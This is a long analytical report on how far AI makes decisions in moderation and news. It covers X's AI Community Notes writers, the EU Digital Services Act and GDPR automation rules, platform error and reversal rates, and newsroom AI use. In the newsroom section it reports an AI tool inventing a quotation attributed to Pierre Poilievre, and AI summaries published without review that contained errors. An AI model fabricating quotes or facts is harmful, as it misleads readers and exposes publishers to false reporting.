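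| June 2026 | 41% (X's system alone) | 52% (X's system alone) | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | | 55% (X's six accounts alone) | DiResta |

The figures for X's own system slightly understate AI's total output, because other AI writers also write notes. X's accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

Well-informed observers expected slower growth. In February Mantzarlis, who built the tracker, felt "pretty confident" that AI would write half of all helpful notes by December, and it reached that share in May. R Street thought AI might produce 10% to 20% of all notes by the middle of 2026, but X's system alone reached 41% in June. Both forecasts came before X, which has its own language models and the money to use them at scale, disclosed that it was running AI writers itself.

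### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

R Street analysed all 423,915 notes from a seven-month period, including those written by 24 AI accounts, and found that the AI notes clearly did better than the human ones. Of the AI notes, 18.0% were judged helpful, against 8.9% of the human notes. Among only the notes that received a verdict of helpful or unhelpful, the helpful shares were 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. AI notes also took less of the volunteers' time, with 304 ratings for each helpful note, against 908 for human notes.

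But AI writers chose from posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about any post. Many human notes warned about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely wrote about. Others argued that a post was not misleading, which the interface does not allow AI writers to do. Some of the AI advantage may come from working on posts where a note was more likely to succeed. AI notes did better in every topic R Street examined, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), so the choice of topic probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even within a topic, though, a post that several users have questioned is a better candidate for a note than one that nobody has noticed.

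In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 18.02% of the human notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 13.07% of the AI notes.

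However, the human notes had a head start because the AI writer received a post only after enough users had questioned it. Where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can fail even if everyone who rates it likes it.

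Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they analysed 108,169 individual ratings from 42,521 people, scoring "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured AI notes by a similar amount. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01.

The second correction kept only the people who had rated every note on a given post, and reran X's scoring algorithm on their ratings. AI notes averaged a helpfulness score of 0.21, and human notes 0.18. With so many ratings removed, only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have reached helpful status, a difference that could easily be chance. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time,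 and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

Raters therefore judged the AI notes slightly better, but the advantage was much smaller than in R Street's raw figures. The AI notes also came from a single writer with a carefully designed process, and R Street found two AI accounts that did much worse than the average human.

X's own system, the largest AI writer, no longer has the timing problem that held back Li and Bakker's writer. In June 2026, when it and someone else both proposed notes on the same post, X's system was first 60% of the time. Being first may account for some of its success.

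Even so, DiResta found that only about 9% of the notes from X's accounts, including those X deletes, are rated helpful. That is half the rate R Street measured for AI writers in earlier months, and lower than the rate of some of the most prolific human writers. X's notes succeeded about as often on posts from the smallest feed as on posts from the largest, so the larger feeds do not explain the lower rate. Far more notes may now be competing for the same volunteers' attention. X's system was still above average in June, when it wrote 41% of all notes but 52% of those rated helpful.

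Both independent studies found AI writers correcting posts that needed no correction. In Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified a meme character's origin but missed that the post was a joke. On Facebook, a system that makes this mistake may remove the post, whereas on X the mistake probably leads to a pointless note that raters reject. R Street still estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on such notes in seven months.

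These comparisons all measure raters' opinions of notes, and a note can persuade people on both sides and still be wrong. In Li and Bakker's study, raters ticked "incorrect" about as often for AI notes as for human ones, but raters who don't check the source may miss a well-written mistake.

### Whether people are still in charge

X's claim that people are in charge depends on the vote, and contributors do use it to stop bad notes. In 2025, CJR found AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen or said his presidency had ended in 2021, and raters kept them from the public. People with different views must also agree before a note is approved, which is a stronger check than one moderator clicking through hundreds of drafts.

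However, most decisions about a note come before the vote, and in X's system, the Community Writer, software makes nearly all of them. A model first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. In June 2026 it discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok then researched the remaining posts and either wrote a note or declined to. One was a general model with detailed instructions, and the other had extra training on what contributors had found helpful.

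Other models checked the drafts. One predicted whether raters would approve, and another compared each draft with recent failures. A third used screenshots of the post and the source to check whether the images matched. According to DiResta, the system produced about 240,000 drafts in June. About 40,000 reached contributors, and some 3,600 of those became helpful notes, according to Miller and colleagues. Software therefore discarded about five drafts for each one that people could rate.

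The system keeps making decisions after contributors start to vote. Every minute, it checks the ratings of its notes and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A few of those notes might have recovered if more people had voted. But X is only withdrawing its own work, as human authors can, and this saves volunteers time. Its system received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of helpful notes.

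Users also have some influence on the earlier stages. Their questions determine which posts enter the feeds, and their past ratings train the models. But that training teaches the system to predict approval rather than to find the most damaging falsehoods. If raters regularly reject notes about vaccines, a model that predicts their votes will learn to avoid the subject.

The vote protects the public from biased notes better than from bias in which posts get checked. A note that favours one side should fail because the other side will reject it, but nobody votes on a post that the system skipped. If X's accounts consistently overlooked false claims from one party, the overall effect would be lopsided even if every note they published were fair. There is no evidence that they do this, and human contributors can fill the gaps. But a single operator now chooses the posts for most published notes,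 although X created the programme so that it would not hold that power itself.

X replies that its system uses the same public interface as everyone else, passes the same tests and has the same quotas. X has also published the system's code. DiResta points out that X still has advantages, because it runs its own models and can search its posts without paying, while outsiders have to buy access to both. Few volunteers could afford to write 240,000 drafts in a month to get 3,600 published.

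Drafts can also do harm without winning a vote. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

The vote has most effect on divisive subjects, where it prevents many accurate notes from appearing. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of the posts it checked that spread false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. DiResta's bot wrote about a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. People and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, and when she checked, about 2% had been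 rated helpful. More AI writers cannot solve this problem, because the notes already proposed don't get enough agreement from voters.

### Added work or replaced work

The number of helpful notes published each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and late September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI as adding to human work. They report that in June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI, 30% only from people, and 28% from both.

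The 42% is hard to interpret. X's team takes it to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and decided not to write another. In some of those cases, the AI note replaced one that a person would have written. In others, the post would have had no note without the AI.

If people produced 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, an 86% increase brings the total to 186. If X's accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, everyone else, including the other AI writers, wrote 84. Human contributors were therefore publishing at least 16% fewer helpful notes than a year earlier. On this estimate, about five-sixths of the helpful notes from X's system were a net addition, and the rest offset the decline in human notes.

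AI did not necessarily cause that decline. Indicator reported that the number of people who wrote at least one note in a given month was already down 8.4% in 2025, and that only 29% of those who started in early 2023 were still writing two years later.

People also still seem to be proposing notes. R Street counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month up to March 2026. If the 40,000 notes from X's system were 41% of the total in June, everyone else wrote about 58,000 in four weeks, and presumably most of those were by people. If people still write about as many notes but fewer of them are published, AI may be displacing them mainly by getting raters' attention first. That could later discourage volunteers, who have little reason to continue if their notes never appear.

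X is also testing notes that AI and people write together. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes "collaborative notes", in which a contributor asks for a note, AI drafts it and people improve it. If these become common, sorting notes into AI and human ones will be a less useful way to tell who decided what.

### Grok and the ranking of the feed

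A note affects one post at a time, whereas the ranking of X's main feed determines which posts people see at all. X published code for that ranking in January 2026. It uses a model built on Grok's architecture, but gives it a different job from the Grok that writes notes. The model takes a user's past likes, replies and reposts and predicts how likely the user is to respond to a new post in various ways, including by blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

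score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Unwelcome reactions such as blocking lower a post's score. The formula ranks posts by how users are expected to behave, as social networks did long before language models, and no person approves the order before users see it. Unlike in Community Notes, X's users influence the feed only through what they click.

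## The European Union: a legal limit on automated decisions, and a record of them

Meta and X largely chose for themselves how much to leave to people. In the European Union, both must also follow the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online services handle illegal content and enforce their own rules. It limits automation in appeals. It also created a public database of platforms' decisions, which received 3.7 billion entries in the six months to August 2026.

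### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, stops their payments or suspends their account. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires each statement to identify the rule applied and explain how to object. Where applicable, the statement must also describe "the use made of automated means in taking the decision" and disclose whether software found the post. If the resident who photographed the flag over the school lived in an EU country, Facebook would have to tell her whether it used software to find her picture or to decide to remove it.

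Platforms other than small firms must also send each statement to the public database, without personal data. Platforms issue no statement when they leave a post up, so the database has no entry when one of Meta's LLMs clears a reported post from the review queue. Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so the database omits much of what spam filters do.

Article 15 requires reports at least once a year, and platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish them twice a year. The reports must describe the automated tools, their purposes and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

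Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

The DSA has no such rule for the first decision. Recital 54, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the binding articles, mentions platforms restricting content "exclusively by automated means" (quoted from *Chapter III*, an edition of the text by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Facebook could therefore remove the resident's photograph before any person had seen it, as long as a person took part in the decision on her complaint.

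The law does not specify how large that part must be. Recital 58 calls for "human review" of complaints, but an AI system could arguably draft each answer for an employee to approve with one click. Automation bias could then lead the employee to approve the drafts without really checking them.

Two other provisions keep people involved. Article 12 entitles users to contact the company through a channel that does not rely solely on automated tools, so Meta could not make its AI support assistant the only point of contact. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

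### Article 22 of the GDPR

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to limiting first decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

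Removing one photograph would probably not be significant enough to qualify. Closing an account that provides someone's income might be, but the platform could argue that its contract with millions of users makes automation necessary. If that argument succeeded, the user would have a right to human involvement only after the decision, much as under the DSA.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). Member states then resisted, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of their first compromise had dropped the change.

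Their second compromise, from April, keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A company could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would strengthen a platform's case for closing accounts automatically.

The amendment is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament would begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position.

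### How many decisions are fully automated

In August 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 42% of the decisions reported over the previous six months were fully automated. The figure covers 365 platforms, including online shops, and two of the three most common kinds of violation were unsafe or prohibited products and faulty consumer information. It mostly describes services other than the eight largest social networks. Those networks reported 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025, equal to about a sixth of the 3.7 billion that all platforms reported in the six months to August 2026.

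Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed those 630 million statements and compared them with the companies' own reports for the same six months, the first reports to follow a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the reports and the database now use the same categories so that outsiders can check one against the other.

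| Platform | Statements, second half of 2025 | Automation according to the database | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | No decision fully automated | Extensive automation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | A similar share |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partly automated, after detection without automation | Very high levels of full automation |
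| Instagram | 53.2 million | No decision fully automated | Extensive automation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost no automation | 20.9 million actions under its own rules, none of them in the database |

The differences between platforms may therefore reflect how companies label decisions more than how they moderate. Suppose a moderator bans a picture and software then removes every copy. One company could label each removal fully automated because nobody looked at that copy, while another could label it partly automated because a person made the original decision. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define these terms more precisely.

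X's entries are the least believable. They cover only illegal content, and X labelled nearly all of it as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. X claimed to have handled almost all of it without automation on the day users posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Even the number of decisions differs between the two sources. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contains 169 million. For content posted by its users, YouTube reported 30 million, but the database contains 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that companies may produce the two records through partly separate processes.

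The inconsistent labels also make it hard to measure how automation has changed since the database opened in September 2023. Earlier studies found that Facebook, Instagram and X disclosed far more automation in their reports than in the database. If Meta relabelled the 237 million statements from Facebook and Instagram as fully automated, the share among the eight networks would rise by 38 percentage points without any change in how Meta moderates. The overall average could also shift only because online shops submitted more or fewer statements.

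### Why "automated" does not mean generative AI

Article 17 requires a platform to disclose that it used automation, but not what kind. A word filter, a classifier, an LLM and a match against a list of known images can all produce the same entry in the database, so a platform could replace its classifier with an LLM without the change showing there.

When an LLM replaces a moderator, the database entry should change from partly to fully automated. But Meta did not label any of its statements "fully automated" in late 2025, although its own reports describe extensive automation. Unless Meta has since improved its labelling, the database would not show that LLMs have taken over about half of the company's human review requests. Companies must describe their tools in Article 15 reports, so they may mention LLMs there, but they do not have to count the decisions made by each type of model.

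### The error rates that platforms publish

The required error figures can also mislead. Soon after the EU adopted the DSA, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that "accuracy" was too vague. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate.

The common template therefore also includes precision, the share of flagged posts that actually break the rules, and recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that a system flags. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, which means its systems missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for users' content. That recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

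Instagram's reported precision was 97%. The minimum figures in Meta's own worldwide reports were lower for both platforms, perhaps because they include decisions by people as well as software.

Large platforms must also give these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could show whether automation works worse in those with fewer speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

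All of these figures depend on a person judging whether the software's decisions were right. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that an automated system does not record its own mistakes as mistakes. The platforms themselves arrange the human judgement behind the published figures.

### What 50 million reversals reveal

Users' appeals provide evidence from outside the company. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversed decisions include some made by people as well as some made by software, so the total does not measure AI errors.

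Services differ widely in how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the platforms' reports, Maynard calculates that the largest services reversed their original decision in 39% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A shop may restore a listing because the seller has since supplied a missing document, even if the removal was right at the time.

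TikTok's figures show why a reversal rate is not an error rate. TikTok restricted content 259 million times on its own initiative, received 15.4 million complaints and reversed 46.2% of the decisions in question. For every 1,000 restrictions, there were about 60 complaints and 28 reversals. The complaints reveal nothing about the other 940 restrictions, so the overall error rate depends on an assumption about them:

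| Assumed share of the other 940 that were wrong | Mistakes among them | Mistakes including the 28 reversals | Error rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 47 | 75 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 188 | 216 | 21.6% |

The error rate would be 46% only if the other 940 restrictions were wrong as often as those that users challenged, which is unlikely. But 2.8% is probably too low, because many wronged users never complain. The calculation also assumes that TikTok decided every complaint correctly.

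TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, which would mean about 24 wrongful removals in 1,000. That is fewer than the 28 it reversed, even before counting mistakes nobody challenged. The two figures do not cover exactly the same decisions, because precision describes only the automated systems, while the reversals can also include decisions to reject people's reports. Still, the comparison suggests platforms' own estimates of precision may be too favourable.

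Very few users go on to an independent dispute body. The largest services faced 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. People who persist this long probably have unusually strong cases, so this rate is even less representative of all decisions.

### Removal deadlines

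Other laws encourage platforms to automate by giving them little time to act. The DSA requires only a "timely" response to reports of illegal content, but the EU's regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order. The US Take It Down Act gives them 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown reports that it was published without their consent. In February 2026, India cut its deadline for obeying takedown orders from 36 hours to three, and its deadline for acting on complaints about such images from 24 hours to two.

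A company with enough staff can have a moderator examine a reported image within 48 hours. To meet a limit of one to three hours, it needs people on duty day and night who can read the language of the post, whereas software is always available.

The penalties can also favour removal. Under the Take It Down Act, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that fails to comply, but a platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. A company that cannot check every report in time therefore has a reason to let software approve doubtful reports, including false ones from people who want to silence someone.

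This pressure does not always favour LLMs. When an authority has already identified a post, the platform may only need to delete it and find identical copies, which older matching tools do well. An LLM is more useful when the platform must judge whether a report is valid, for example by checking whether an image reported as intimate shows what the complainant claims.

### Why the law slows appeals more than first decisions

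The DSA has not stopped platforms from automating nearly all first decisions. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated while the law was in force, and the DSA did not require a person to review them first. Article 22 of the GDPR might protect some people who lose an account or income, but it is unlikely to cover most removals. Short deadlines push platforms to automate more.

The main legal limit on automation applies to appeals, and meeting it takes far fewer staff than human review of every decision would. If an employee spent one minute on each of TikTok's 15.4 million complaints, the work would take about 270 full-time staff half a year. Spending a minute on each of the 259 million restrictions would take about 4,500 staff over the same period. A platform can therefore comply with the DSA while automating nearly all of its first decisions, and the number of reviewers it needs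 will depend on how many people complain.

That gives companies a reason to make complaining difficult. The DSA requires complaint systems to be easy to use, and the Commission has begun to press platforms on this. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue, according to *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a summary of the Commission's preliminary findings by the law firm RPC. The DSA gives users outside the EU no right to human involvement in an appeal, so a company that wants to automate appeals as well can start with those users.

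## Newsrooms: from drafting text to choosing the news

The Digital Services Act regulates what platforms do with their users' posts, but it leaves newspapers and broadcasters free to choose and write their own stories. A publisher can therefore give AI as much of that work as its staff, readers and the libel courts will tolerate. Several large publishers now have AI write first drafts, but people still make most of the decisions about what to publish.

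### What AI does at each stage of a story

Suppose the resident sends her photograph of the flag over the school to a newspaper instead of posting it. Somebody has to recognise it as news, write and edit the story, choose a headline, decide to publish it and choose its place on the home page.

When reporters look for stories, AI mostly makes suggestions. Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* (2026) describes tools at Reach, the largest commercial news publisher in the UK, that scan council agendas for items a reporter might pursue. The reporter decides which to follow up. But few reporters will read a whole agenda after software has picked out the interesting parts, so an item the tool misses may never become a story.

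AI does more of the drafting. Reach uses a tool called Mantis Scribe to turn long documents into first drafts and to rewrite one story for several local sites. McClatchy, an American newspaper company, has its own tool, the "Content Scaling Agent". A McClatchy negotiator told the union at the *Sacramento Bee* that it "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). At *The Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, where AI drafts some stories, one reporter said, "I still decide what the news is", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Writing and news judgement are hard to separate in practice, because whoever writes the first paragraph decides what the story is about.

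In editing, AI usually makes suggestions that a journalist accepts or declines. *The Independent*'s in-house system searches its 40-year archive and offers reporters background for the story they are writing. Headline suggestions work in much the same way but have caused more friction. During a strike by nearly 500 *Guardian* journalists in December 2024, managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that the union objected and that management disputes the details.

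Software has more independence on the home page. In September 2026 Arc XP, a technology company built inside *The Washington Post*, launched Compass, which rebuilds a publisher's home page for each returning reader (Arc XP, 2026). Someone who followed a wildfire on Monday and comes back on Thursday sees a recap of what she missed, while a first-time visitor sees a different page. Editors can pin, boost or bury any story, but they cannot look at every version of the page, so they set priorities and the software chooses what each reader sees. Arc XP doesn't present Compass as generative AI, and says the recap uses the newsroom's own reporting "rather than a generated summary".

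At most established newsrooms, people still make the decision to publish, at least according to the newsrooms' stated policies. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi compared public documents from three of these newsrooms, covering the period up to 2025. Reuters uses automation to speed up financial news, but its journalists verify AI-generated material before publication. The BBC requires human review and labels AI content, and *The Guardian* limits AI to supporting tasks such as transcription and document analysis.

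Such policies cannot show how carefully a busy editor reads. In July 2026 the British site Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with an apparent ChatGPT offer to write alternative headlines or shorten the story further. Anyone who had read the post to the end would have deleted the offer. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such mistakes, records similar text left in by *The Telegraph* and *Marie Claire Australia*.

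### What surveys of journalists measure

Surveys show that AI use is widespread, but using AI is different from delegating to it. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) presents a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a company that serves public-relations departments. Only 21% said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The survey counts reporters as users whether they have AI transcribe one interview a month or write every story.

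The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarising interviews and other audio (41%). In brainstorming, the journalist chooses among the ideas. Research is riskier, because a reporter who doesn't check the answer has in effect let the AI decide what to report as fact.

The Future Newsrooms Study 2026 comes closer to measuring delegation. The study is by FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*' consultancy for media companies, and WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers. Its 448 respondents came from newsrooms in 86 countries, and most were chief editors or senior executives. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* that 78% used AI for transcription and translation. Only 10% used "agentic" AI, which carries out the work autonomously, for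 these tasks, and agentic use was no higher for any other newsroom task.

More than 10% of newsrooms may have delegated at least one task to AI, since different newsrooms can delegate different tasks. But tasks like transcribing interviews don't involve deciding what to publish, so the share that lets AI decide any particular editorial question is probably well below 10%.

When asked what stands in the way of wider use, respondents in the same study named a lack of technical skills or AI expertise (61%), "cultural resistance or scepticism" (52%) and unclear uses or strategy (45%). Mayhew's article calls cultural resistance the "biggest barrier", although more respondents named a lack of skills. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since the three figures add up to 158%.

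These answers also come mainly from managers explaining why their staff don't use AI more. When Cision surveyed journalists, about four in five said they use it. Both can be true if journalists accept AI for transcription but resist it for writing. A lack of training is another explanation, because 61% of the newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills. The organisers also have an interest in the subject, as FT Strategies sells advice on AI and Arc XP sponsored the study.

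### Cases in which AI made the editorial decision

Politico, the American political news company, is the clearest case of a major publisher delegating fully to AI. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, it ran "Live Summaries" that AI wrote and no editor checked. It also offered paying subscribers the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which produced policy reports under Politico's name, again without editorial review. According to the journalists' union, both products made serious mistakes.

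The union's contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, good-faith negotiations and human oversight. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and won in arbitration on 26 November 2025. The arbitrator concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". In 2026 Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The union's releases are partisan about how bad the errors were, but the ruling and the closures are matters of record.

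*The Independent* has used AI since early 2025 to summarize its own articles for its Bulletin site and app, with human editors overseeing the summaries. The AI makes the first selection of facts, and an editor can restore any it leaves out. This safeguard depends on the editor comparing the summary with the original article, because the summary alone does not show what is missing.

Chief executive Christian Broughton told Press Gazette's event that editors who make full use of the company's AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't. His figure covers all the tools, not only Bulletin, and the report does not explain how the company measured productivity. If *The Independent* counts revenue per editor, the figure could partly reflect which editors work on the most profitable products. AI brought in 7% of the company's £55 million revenue in 2025, or nearly £4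 million, but that total doesn't show how much Bulletin earned.

In the autumn of 2026, an AI tool at Reach picked out the news in a planning document. Staff gave the tool, Mantis Scribe, 35 pages about replacing an old mill with industrial units. According to page 33, the developers would also demolish the café at the entrance. Mantis Scribe wrote a ten-paragraph draft that led with the café. David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, presented this as a success, and a reporter might well have missed that detail.

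Reach published the story on the Facebook page of one of its titles. Higgerson's account suggests that the woman who runs the café learned of the plan from the coverage. The tool had found what local readers would care about most, but someone still had to decide whether to ring the café before publishing, which no document could have prompted. The AI suggested the angle, but Reach's staff had the final decision because they could have rewritten or rejected the draft.

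In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for *The Plain Dealer*, found her name on an article that its website, Cleveland.com, had published while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site called the byline an error and reassigned the article to its "Express Desk", which uses AI to help produce stories that staff then review and edit. It is unclear who reviewed the article, or whether a person or a program added her name.

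Four of the paper's current and former journalists had already described falling quality and morale, and one said that AI-written stories had minimal guardrails. Editor Chris Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts. The paper still uses its Express Desk. Durbin's case does not prove that the article went unreviewed, but a byline normally identifies the person responsible for a story, and this one named someone who had never seen it.

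Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, went much further. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that the network had laid off dozens of writers, effectively replaced them with AI and published a huge number of articles under invented names. One Space Daily article opened with the AI system's statement that it had "all the verified sources" it needed and would now write the piece. The company admitted using fake bylines before May 2026 and says human editors now review and approve articles. According to Futurism, the sites still appear to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team".

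New companies can also build a newsroom around AI from the start. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports on publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write, fact-check and manage the workflow. When AI both writes and fact-checks an article, the person who approves it has less independent evidence that it is correct.

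### Responsibility, contracts and the law

An established publisher has a reputation to protect, and in most countries it can be sued for what it prints. In April 2026 *The New York Times* published a quotation attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that an AI tool had made up while summarising his views. The newspaper took more than two weeks to correct it and blamed the reporter for not checking. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* suspended a journalist after a similar failure. Both newspapers held the journalist responsible rather than the software, which gives journalists a strong reason to check AI output.

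Publishers still disagree about how much of the writing AI may do. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a disclaimer to a Harvard professor's column because he had used AI to condense it, which the paper's rules forbid. Less than two weeks later *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it expressed his genuine opinion.

A newsroom's own rules bind it only as long as management wants them to. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, says publishers "can change them at will". Union contracts are harder to escape, as Politico found in arbitration, but they have limited reach and can be slow to enforce. Politico's covers a little over 225 journalists, and the arbitration took 15 months from the first grievance to the ruling. A publisher without a union, or with a contract that doesn't address AI, faces no comparable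 obstacle.

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026. The bill originally contained sections on human oversight of AI and on protecting journalists' jobs, as its successive versions in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) show. The version that passed only requires news organisations to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI if people in New York can read it, and provides for enforcement of that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after her signature.

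Critics object to the bill mainly because they think it infringes press freedom and is too vague. Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) quotes Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, who argues that the bill would violate the First Amendment by forcing publishers to carry the state's preferred message. He also worries that courts could halt publication of unlabelled material. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, says the word "substantially" is too vague to follow because it could cover anything from polished grammar to AI research. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that small outlets would suffer most.

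Hochul has shown some sympathy for such arguments. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she vetoed a different bill, partly because it might violate free-speech protections. That bill would have required chatbots to warn users that the chatbots' answers may be inaccurate. It covered all generative AI, including artistic uses, so the veto is only a hint of what she will do with the narrower one.

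Even if she signs it, the law would not stop a newspaper from letting AI write and publish a story that nobody checks. It would only require the newspaper to disclose this in a label. Its effect on how much newspapers delegate to AI would therefore depend on how readers react to the label.

### The comfort gap

Only 12% of people surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) said they were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, while 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist. The institute calls this difference the "comfort gap". YouGov ran the survey in June and July 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US.

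Adding some human oversight to AI-made news raised the share of people comfortable with it by nine percentage points, to 21%. The share was 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI. People seem to care more about who leads the work than about whether someone checks it, so an editor's approval of an AI draft may reassure them less than publishers hope. Only 33% believed that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

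People were also more comfortable with AI when it worked behind the scenes:

| Use of AI by journalists | Share comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translating an article | 53% |
| Writing a headline | 41% |
| Rewriting an article for different readers | 30% |
| Making a realistic image when no photograph exists | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

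These figures had barely changed since 2024, although the share of people who used generative AI every week had risen from 18% to 34%. People have become more familiar with AI, but so far this has done little to make them want it in the news.

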